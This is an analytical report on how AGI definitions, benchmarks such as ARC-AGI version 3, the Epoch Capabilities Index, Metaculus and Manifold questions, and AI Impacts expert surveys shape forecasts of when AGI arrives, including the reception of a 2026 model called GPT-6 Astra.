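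ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It said it had made clear at the launch of version 3 that saturating the test (scoring so high that the test no longer measures progress) would not be "proof of achieving AGI." If ARC Prize had said at launch that saturation would prove AGI, its response to Astra would be a clear case of moving the goalposts.

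The record mostly supports ARC Prize. After o3's success on version 1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", in a passage that Willison quotes. In the spring of 2026, no model had reached 1% on version 3. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on it, told Push to Talk that saturating it would not mean AGI, but that AGI had not arrived while it remained unsolved. TBPN Digest (2026) reports in its summary of the version 3 launch that work on version 4 had already begun and that a fifth was planned. Under Chollet's criterion, the field could declare AGI once ARC Prize could find no more gaps to test.

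Other statements suggested an easier standard. ARC Prize's 2025 preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, said that AGI could be declared when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and introduced version 3 as a way to measure that. The April 2026 post on human performance opened by saying that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human. Someone who had read only these pages could reasonably have expected ARC Prize to declare AGI once a machine beat the human baseline. The launch post and the technical paper don't discuss whether a pass would amount to AGI.

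ARC Prize's full definition of AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is much broader than playing 135 small games, so the September statement is consistent with it. ARC Prize kept its standard, although some of its publicity had implied a lower one. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that version 3 measures one specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means no single test will ever be enough.

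On this view, a machine that fails an ARC-AGI test is not AGI, because ordinary people find the tasks easy, but passing doesn't show that a machine is AGI. The only evidence that AGI has arrived would be the designers' failure to come up with another test, which depends on how hard they look and how quickly they build. Development of version 3 began in early 2025 and took more than a year, and Astra then scored close to the maximum within six months. Until the next version is finished, no ARC test can show that Astra falls short, so the lack of a declaration that AGI has arrived is weak evidence about whether Astra qualifies.

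The next version could also raise the standard. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether systems can improve themselves. If most people can't do these things, a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacks an ordinary human ability, and the series would be measuring something different.

The designers' failed predictions are another reason for caution. Donkers personally thought that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate version 3, and that a big laboratory would not manage it by spending money, but a big laboratory did so within six months. ARC Prize also wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game. As with Hofstadter and chess, the people who knew the test best misjudged what it would take to pass. Either the designers overestimated what the games require or they underestimated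 AI systems, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Why functional definitions report late

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often call AGI: machines become capable of the work, organisations deploy them, and society changes as a result. OpenAI's Charter describes only the first, since its definition requires that systems outperform humans, not that anyone use them. But someone checking whether the definition has been met will probably look for machines doing the work, which is evidence of deployment.

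ARC Prize reports that Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. It paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra therefore matched human performance at about 27 times the basic human price, and no employer who wanted these games played would have hired it. If the price halved every year, it would take almost five years to reach $13. Under a definition that counts only the work machines are actually doing, nothing would change during that time. Prices also don't always fall from one model to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra costs about 75% more per task than its predecessor on tests of general intelligence.

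The remaining difficulty is that two honest judges could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the Charter's condition is close to being met. Business Standard compared the Charter's wording with results that OpenAI had published for Astra. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 59.3% on realistic office tasks in Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores are impressive, but they don't show how often people succeed at the same tasks, so they can't establish that Astra outperforms anyone. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor when the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested it on workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

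### Attempts to combine the two

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to remove the delay by defining AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It rates breadth and performance separately. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. The chatbots of 2023 counted as "Emerging" AGI, the lowest of the general levels. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore just be talking about different levels. But Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks, so nobody can yet apply the Competent level the way they would score a test.

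*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory to divide human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because a system with full marks on every ability except long-term memory storage would score 90% and still forget everything it learned at work. The list also leaves out physical skills, which a definition based on paid work would have to include.

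Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop this definition, but when executives claimed AGI in September 2026, he pointed to a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence. The dates don't support the charge that he invented a harder standard afterwards. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on the ten tasks at the end of 2024, well before Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition. However, Marcus did have two published standards and could cite whichever suited his argument.

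The AGI Society, a research association, addressed the same September claims by comparing Astra with many published tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) starts from the position that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The proposals it reviews include Turing's game, the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which tests whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. It also reviews the Marcus–Brundage tasks, where a system would have to complete at least eight.

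The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models to compare Astra against Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for. It also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. The Society is strict about crediting each result to the system that produced it. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, but a different, more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Marcus's point about replacing jobs with specialised systems applies here too, so forecasters who write "an AI system" in a definition should say whether a single system has to do everything on the list.

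### Fixed definitions against the systems of late 2026

The table applies several definitions as originally written. It also includes two ARC-AGI scores that a forecaster might have adopted as definitions, although ARC Prize never said that reaching them would amount to AGI.

| Definition | Date | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast: fool 30% of interrogators after five minutes | 1950 | Met | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human 69–76% of the time |
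| OpenAI's Charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 2018 | Untested | Astra scored 41% to 73% on three tests of computer and office work, with no matching human scores |
| Human-level score on ARC-AGI version 1 | 2019 | Met | Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, and two people scored 97% and 98% |
| "Competent" in *Levels of AGI* | 2023 | Untested | No agreed list of tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | 2024 | Unmet | Marcus knew of no system that had done any of them when Astra came out |
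| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | 2025 | Unmet by GPT-5 | GPT-5 scored 57%, and later models need a new assessment |
| Human action efficiency on ARC-AGI version 3 | 2026 | Depends on the harness | Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness |
| ARC Prize: acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | 2026 | Untested | Version 3 covers only small games with fixed rules |

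The Marcus–Brundage row is based on a remark by one of the two bettors, reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He qualified it with "AFAIK", and nobody reports having tested Astra on all ten tasks. The remark is the best available evidence on that definition, but it is much weaker than a test result.

Machines have clearly met only narrow definitions, and three of the four broadest ones in the table are untested. A forecaster who adopted the Charter's definition in 2018 therefore can't treat 2026 as a year in which machines were properly tested against it and fell short.

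### Continuous measures in place of a label

Some of this trouble comes from asking a yes-or-no question about something that improves gradually. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead puts models on a single scale by combining their results on many benchmarks. Roughly, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores that models have achieved. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models link the tests.

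Epoch AI's pages, including *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), list scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for Astra. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On ARC-AGI version 3, by contrast, the best result went from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in less than six months. Scores on a test with a narrow range of difficulty can jump suddenly while broader ability rises steadily, so a forecaster who watched only version 3 would have been too pessimistic in June and perhaps too excited in September.

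Continuous measures have their own kind of definitional drift. When Epoch adds results, it re-estimates the whole scale, so unchanged models get new scores. The effect has been small so far. A later edition moved o1 from 142.3 to 142.7, which is about ten days of progress at recent rates. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis has changed much more. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on it, level with its predecessor. On 7 September Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index, and its new table put Astra at 53. If the 61 came from the older version, as seems likely, the change of version alone lowered Astra's score by eight points.

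Mistakes in the underlying tests also lead to revisions. In June 2026 Epoch corrected FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest section, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best score on that section was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The rise is far too large for the corrections to explain, but the two scores come from different sets of questions. Measuring the rise exactly would require retesting the old models on the new set.

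Ceilings are harder to deal with. On the corrected set, 97.6% means 42 problems out of 43, and Epoch declared the section saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Under the formula, such scores are nearly useless for measuring further progress. On a benchmark with a = 0.1, an improvement from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but one from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7 points, or about half a year of progress. A single ambiguous question can therefore move the estimate by months. The index stays informative only if somebody keeps adding harder tests, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

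An index also has no score that is defined as human-level. To turn a forecast of the index into a forecast of AGI, a forecaster has to choose a number, say 180, and defend it, which brings back the argument over definitions. The forecaster can avoid this by predicting the index itself, for example by giving a 60% chance that some model will pass 180 by the end of 2027. The prediction should name the edition of the index that will be used to settle it.

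## Forecasting questions whose criteria changed or went untested

Metaculus is a website that collects predictions from the public and combines them into a single forecast for each question. Since 18 January 2020 it has run question 3479, which defines the arrival of general AI by four named tests. Metaculus has since changed the question's title, one of the tests imitates a contest that no longer exists, and nobody is known to have put a single system through all four. These problems make non-arrival less informative than it should be for a question with tests written in advance and well over a thousand forecasters.

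### One set of tests under two titles

The question originally asked about AGI by name. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines an AGI as a single unified software system that can do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily do:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest;
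2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande;
3. match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

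"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The author wanted to rule out a system made of four separate programs joined together for the test.

The same question, written by the Metaculus user Anthony, is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The title changed between July 2020 and mid-April 2022. A companion question from July 2020, Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), still referred to the first Artificial General Intelligence. On 12 April 2022, people in the forum thread *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) were still calling it the AGI prediction, though that may have been shorthand. Within a week, commentators were describing it as a forecast for "weakly general AI".

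The question's criteria stayed the same when its title changed. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) is a copy of the question from March 2023, though it carries the date the question opened. It has the new title and repeats the four original criteria word for word, including the limit on SAT exams. Forecasters were still quoting that limit in 2024, so if Metaculus has dropped it, the change came at least four years after the question opened.

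The new title was probably not a case of moving the goalposts, because the reason for the more modest name was on record before any machine had passed the tests. The original text already noted that AGI is hard to define, and described these tests as setting "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question about machines matching humans.

Still, the change of title can mislead anyone who tracks the forecast by name. On 23 August 2020, Metaculus opened a harder question, number 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its web address still contains 3479's former title, "first artificial general intelligence system". The forecast for 3479 was 2036 in April 2022, and the forecast for 5121 was February 2033 in June 2026. A reader who took both as "the Metaculus date for AGI" would think that it had moved three years earlier, but the date for 3479 had moved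 nearly eight years earlier, to June 2028.

### The four tests in 2026

**The Turing test was not formally tried.** *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 essay, reconstructs the rules of the Loebner finals from archived pages. There were four judges and four rounds, and in each round a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Mitsuku, which won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, fell far short of that. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, apparently without judges, and then ended it.

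Even a perfect imitation of a person would sometimes fail under these rules, as the essay points out. If each judge can only guess, the program has an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four. The question requires a system to pass "reliably" but doesn't specify how many contests it must win.

The closest evidence is Jones and Bergen's 15-minute Turing test, in which interrogators mistook GPT-5 with a persona for the human 59% of the time. At that rate it would fool two or more of four judges in about 81% of contests. But their interrogators were ordinary participants, while the Loebner judges were experts with 25 minutes each. The essay calls this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. A judge could also identify most commercial chatbots by asking for something their makers have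 trained them to refuse. Someone would have to prepare a system specially for the test, and no company has an obvious reason to do so.

A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), depended on the prize itself. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, and it resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Question 3479 can still be resolved without the prize because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win. But the contest's organisers used to hold a test every year, and now a developer or researcher has to arrange one.

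**The Winograd schema criterion has very probably been met.** Kocijan and colleagues reported that a model scored 90.1% on the standard set in November 2019, two months before the question opened, and that later models reached near-human scores on WinoGrande. A strict judge might still want one of today's systems to score 90% on a named set.

**The SAT mathematics criterion is easily within reach, but probably not under the stated conditions.** A system that can solve almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems should have no trouble with a school exam. The obstacle is the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which surely includes more than ten SAT exams, and they seldom publish a full list of what they used. One trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold,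 observed that nobody would exclude SAT questions from training just to satisfy Metaculus.

The limit had the sensible purpose of stopping a system from passing by memory. An SAT paper written after the model's training ended would do the same, but the criterion doesn't offer that alternative. Dropping the limit would make the question easier and arguably better, but it would be unfair to anyone who had predicted a late date because of the limit, since they would then be forecasting a different event.

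Traders on the same Manifold market said that no system had mastered **Montezuma's Revenge** to the required degree. GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI version 3 suggests that a current system might manage it, but those games wait for the player to move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires quick and precise control. The attempt could also be expensive. If a model chose four actions a second at one cent each, 100 hours of play would take 1.44 million actions and cost $14,400. Few researchers would pay that to settle a question about an old video game when they have newer games designed for testing AI.

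A forecaster on the question moved their estimate from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind published Gato, a single network that handled both language tasks and game playing. The forecaster explained in 2022 that their main doubt had been whether anyone would combine the two in one system. Part of the revision was therefore about what researchers would try, not what machines could do.

AGI can therefore fail to arrive on record because nobody runs a fixed test, just as it can because the standard rises. As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose a system has all the required abilities. There is a 50% chance that somebody stages a suitable Turing test for it, a 40% chance that somebody tries it on the Atari game, and a 10% chance that its developer can show it was trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. If these are independent, the chance that all the evidence ever appears is 0.5 × 0.4 ×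 0.1 = 2%. Without the SAT limit, it would be 20%. A single clause that nobody has a reason to satisfy can thus make the record almost useless as evidence of what the system can do.

The rules allow the question to resolve without a demonstration if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system could meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. This makes it more likely that a qualifying system will be detected, but it also makes a false alarm possible, and the outcome of a question with four concrete tests may depend on the opinions of three people.

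### Eleven months without an arrival

On 31 August 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. By 26 July 2026 the question had not resolved. If forecasters had learned nothing else, how far should the median have moved?

26 July 2026 falls 198 days into the 465 days between the first two of those dates. Assuming that the probability is spread evenly over that period,

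chance of arrival by 26 July 2026 = 25% + 25% × 198/465 = 35.6%

Non-arrival rules out this 35.6% and leaves 64.4%. The new median is the date by which half of the remainder has been used up:

position of the new median in the old forecast = 35.6% + 64.4%/2 = 67.8%

That point is 71% of the way from April 2027 to June 2030, which is July 2029. The even spread is an approximation. If we instead assume that, within each period, the chance of arrival is the same every day until it happens, the date is May 2029.

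So eleven months of waiting should have moved the median about 27 months later. The median moves by more than the time elapsed because the old forecast had a long tail. Non-arrival removes the early dates, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.

The actual median on Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026 was 23 August 2028, almost eleven months earlier than the calculated date. By 26 October, Metaculus's median had dropped to 3 September 2027, while the same calculation for that day gives November 2029. The table adds several other dates and the medians for question 5121.

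| Date of forecast | 3479, from non-arrival alone | 3479, actual median | 5121, actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | Apr 2027 | Jul 2032 |
| 20 October 2025 | – | May 2027 | Oct 2033 |
| 4 November 2025 | – | Nov 2027 | Jun 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | May 2029 | Jun 2028 | Feb 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | Jul 2029 | Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | Nov 2029 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2030 |

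### Why the forecast came out earlier

The calculation treats an unresolved question as proof that no system has qualified, but the rules set the arrival date as the day the system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if the judges accept it later. A model released in June 2026 could in principle resolve the question in 2028 with an arrival date of June 2026.

If a qualifying system would have had a 60% chance of being recognised by 26 July (d = 0.6), the median moves only to August 2028, which is where it actually was, and there is an 18% chance that some system had already qualified. The July figure can therefore be explained without any good news about AI. Forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but we can't tell from their median alone whether they doubted the record or had seen a year of faster progress than they expected.

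For October, however, getting September 2027 in the same way would require a d of about 0.15, and it is hard to see why a qualifying system would have become so much easier to miss in three months. News is a better explanation, since OpenAI launched Astra in September. The median for 5121 also moved earlier by almost two years between July and October.

The lower quartile of the October forecast was 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past, so the forecasters together gave at least a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already been announced. Some of this may come from people who had not updated old predictions. The rest must come from people who think that Astra or some other existing system could pass. It would help if they named the system and the tests it still has to take.

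Changes in who is forecasting can also move a median. According to *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, about 60 people joined within a few days in April 2022, an increase of around 20%. If 60 newcomers join 300 forecasters and all predict earlier dates than the existing median, the new median falls at the 40th percentile of the old predictions, even if no existing forecaster changes their mind. Over the past year, the number of forecasters rose from 1,674 to about 1,800, so newcomers alone could have moved the median only to about the 46th percentile of the old predictions. But the question did attract more attention, gaining 65 comments between late June and late October 2026, compared with 52 in the previous seven and a half months.

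Between 20 October and 4 November 2025, the Metaculus median moved from 9 May 2027 to 10 November 2027. Two weeks without an arrival can explain only a small part of this six-month shift, and no AI result from those weeks is an obvious reason for the rest. A forecaster shouldn't read much into any single movement of this size.

The most damaging possibility is that many people ignore the criteria and predict "AGI" in whatever sense they have in mind. One sign of this is that Astra's release seems to have moved the forecast a long way, although it came with no Loebner-type test, no game of Montezuma's Revenge and no assurance about SAT exams. The SAT limit is another sign, because the chance that a system meets all four criteria can't be higher than the chance that it meets the least likely one. Anybody who thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer will document a system that meets the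 SAT limit by 2028 can't consistently give 50% to all four.

The forecasts may be defensible if the forecasters expect Anthony and his two experts to overlook the SAT limit when a system plainly meets the spirit of the question. They would then be correctly predicting the judges' behaviour, and the written criteria would be only a rough guide to what will count.

Related forecasts also conflict with each other. In March 2023, Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* highlighted the medians for 3479 and 5121, which were about eight years apart. A commenter, Christopher King, pointed out that the median on another Metaculus question was only 42.6 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Together, these medians put superintelligence before ordinary general AI, though it should not come first. The mismatch was smaller but still present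 in October 2026, when the medians for 3479 and 5121 were about 38 months apart and the forecast time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28.1 months.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for question 5121. Another commenter attributed the mismatch to different criteria, and a system could be superintelligent at research without being able to assemble a model car, which 5121 requires.

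Metaculus could ask the same forecasters to estimate separately how likely each criterion of question 3479 is to be met and how likely the judges are to waive it. If their answers implied a much later date than the headline forecast, they would have been predicting something other than the question as written.

### Question 5121

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a March 2026 copy of the harder question's own four criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio, and are told to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. It must average at least 90% across a large set of questions from many fields of expertise. The last criterion is a test on which only the system's first answer counts.

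Question 5121 also sets a higher standard of comparison. A typical graduate could easily complete the tasks in 3479, but each task in 5121 need only be one that "at least some humans" can complete. Few people could average 90% on expert questions in dozens of fields, so a machine that failed to do so might still be as capable as most people.

Question 5121 is in one respect less likely to go untested. A single demonstration of the Turing test or the assembly task is enough, and a sufficiently similar test also counts, so nobody has to revive a particular contest or find that exact Ferrari kit. But somebody still has to connect the system to a robot, and a company that makes only software may never do so. Its system could take over most office work while the question remained open.

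The forecast has changed much more than the question. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 article in The Decoder, reported that the median for question 5121 had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, and that the median for question 3479 had moved from October 2042 to January 2026. That January has since passed without an arrival. In October 2026, the median for question 5121 was about a year earlier than in 2023, although more than three years had passed.

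A commenter under Chris_Leong's post extrapolated the sudden fall by fitting a straight line to the forecasts for question 5121, and found that the predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. At that rate, the predicted date and the current date would meet on 9 October 2025. Using only the forecasts since 2022, the commenter got 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without the question resolving. Another commenter pointed out that the choice of line can determine the conclusion, and that the forecasts could equally be read as one steep drop in early 2022 followed by little change.

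### Markets that depend on somebody's judgement

Some questions are resolved by people's judgment, so they don't depend on anyone running a particular test. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 took its name from question 3479, which had a median of 18 October 2025 when the market opened. But the market's creator, Victor Li, said he would resolve it as YES if he believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. When a trader asked whether it could resolve as YES if nobody had attempted the Loebner test but the experts thought a system would pass, Li's answer allowed for that.

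This removes the need to play Montezuma's Revenge, but the experts' opinions may be biased in either direction. One trader objected that industry experts would exaggerate what their products could do. Li basically expected there to be weak AGI by the deadline, but was betting on NO because "i doubt the industry experts wil recognise it as such". The market stood at 29% at one point, but this figure did not reflect only how likely traders thought weak AGI was, since at least one of them was betting on how the experts would judge it.

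Li was also betting on a market he would resolve himself. He was open about this, and the stakes were play money, but a judge with a position has a reason to interpret vague terms in his own favour, and "industry experts" is very vague. Li admitted that the majority was a vague measure too and promised to use common sense.

The definition of AGI can affect a forecast more than the deadline does. Another market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, describes AGI as a system that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. At some point after early November 2025, it gave a 15% chance. On 4 November, Metaculus gave slightly more than 50% for question 3479 by the same deadline and less than 25% for question 5121. The three questions sound alike. The forecasters and their incentives also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap, but 3479 and 5121 share a site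 and scoring rules.

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a smaller market on whether even 5121 is too easy. It will resolve after the Metaculus question does, according to whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It stood at 76%, but with only seven traders, that number means little. Someone who creates such a market before any system has passed the tests has put on record that passing them may not be enough. That makes a later refusal to call the system AGI less suspicious, though it would be more convincing if the creator also wrote down what else the system must do.

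Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is more useful because it copies the criteria of question 5121, so a different group is predicting the same event. If the two forecasts disagree, a difference in definitions can't be the reason. Expert surveys can be compared in the same way if they use the same wording.

### Revising a proxy without changing the milestone

Forecasters also change numbers inside their models, which can look like moving the goalposts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model that predicts when AI will become an "automated coder", able to take over the programming work of an AI company. The prediction is based on METR's measure of the length of tasks that an AI system can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published in April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the task length required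 for an automated coder from three years to one year.

Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the predicted date forward without any new measurement of what machines can do. The difference is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, and the update puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so the change saves about six or seven months, or less if progress accelerates.

Yet the milestone is the same as before. An automated coder still has to be able to do all the programming, and an observer could check whether one exists without knowing anything about task lengths. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the task length a system must reach before it can do that job. Task length is a proxy for that ability, and his estimate of how the two relate can be tested. If a system reaches one-year tasks and AI companies still need human programmers, the new requirement was too low and the automated coder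 has not arrived.

If Kokotajlo had defined an automated coder as a system that completes three-year tasks, lowering the figure to one year would have made the milestone easier, and his old and new dates would refer to different events. Likewise, Metaculus would change its question if it reduced the required number of rooms in Montezuma's Revenge from 24 to 12, whereas a forecaster who decides that the game is easier than it looks only revises a forecast.

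A good deal of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive can come from disagreement about how well proxies such as benchmarks track it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people may expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they consider benchmarks weaker evidence of progress toward AGI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. The same benchmark score could reasonably lead the two to revise their dates by very different amounts.

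A revised proxy still needs scrutiny because a forecaster could keep adjusting the requirement to protect a favourite date. Publishing the forecast under both the old and revised requirements would show this. If a working year is 2,000 hours and current systems can manage 16-hour tasks, one-year tasks are about seven doublings away and three-year tasks about eight and a half. With a doubling time of four months, systems would reach them in about 28 and 34 months. Nearly all of that time comes from extrapolating beyond 16 hours, where METR considers its current measurements unreliable, so the assumption that the trend will continue matters far more than the choice between one year and three.

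## Expert surveys in which the wording changes the date

Metaculus's two AGI questions set different tests, so their forecasts understandably differ by a few years. But in surveys run since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, AI researchers have given dates more than fifty years apart for two descriptions that mean almost the same thing. These surveys are the best measure of how much a definition can matter, because AI Impacts randomly assigns the wording each researcher sees.

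### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about "full automation of labor". An occupation counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation comes "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

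The question about tasks had 1,714 respondents in 2023, and the one about occupations had 774. The table gives the year by which each group's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Answers collected | Respondents in the survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

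The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the survey team is still unsure why the two dates are so far apart.

Respondents put the event about tasks decades before the event about occupations, although the definitions imply that it should come no earlier. Machines that can do every task can do every task that a surgeon or a lorry driver does, so the first event should be at least as hard as the second. An occupation might seem to involve more than a list of tasks, since a surgeon also has to decide what to do next and deal with surprises, but those are tasks too, and it is hard to see them taking another 69 years.

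A forecaster who followed only one wording could have drawn the wrong lesson from the years 2016 to 2022. Neither event arrived in that time, but the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

The 50% dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. This gives a sceptical minority a lot of influence. If 45% of respondents saw almost no chance this century, the average could reach 50% before 2100 only if the other 55% were about 91% sure. The two wordings give much closer dates for a 10% chance, which the 2023 forecasts reached in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

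### What else differed between the questions

Besides the difference in definitions, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". For this to explain the gap, respondents would have to think disruption very likely. If the chance of full automation by 2116 were 80% without disruption, disruption would need a 37.5% chance of preventing it to bring the figure down to 50%.

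The question about occupations also came at the end of a series. Respondents had just estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate may well make total automation seem far off. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of respondents the final question first.

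Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations in an earlier version of the paper. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated give this only limited support, since the most common categories were computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. People may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the estimate for full automation as requiring economic deployment, and a researcher hurrying through a survey could easily do the same.

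No one has tested these explanations against each other. But a third question in the 2023 survey gives some reason to think the date for occupations is the outlier. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At the same rate, the rest would take a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation.

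The answer format also affects the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and half gave its probability by specified years. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast reached 50% in 17 years among people who named years and in 34 among people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts used both formats for both definitions and weighted them equally, so the format doesn't explain the gap between the definitions, but its effect suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

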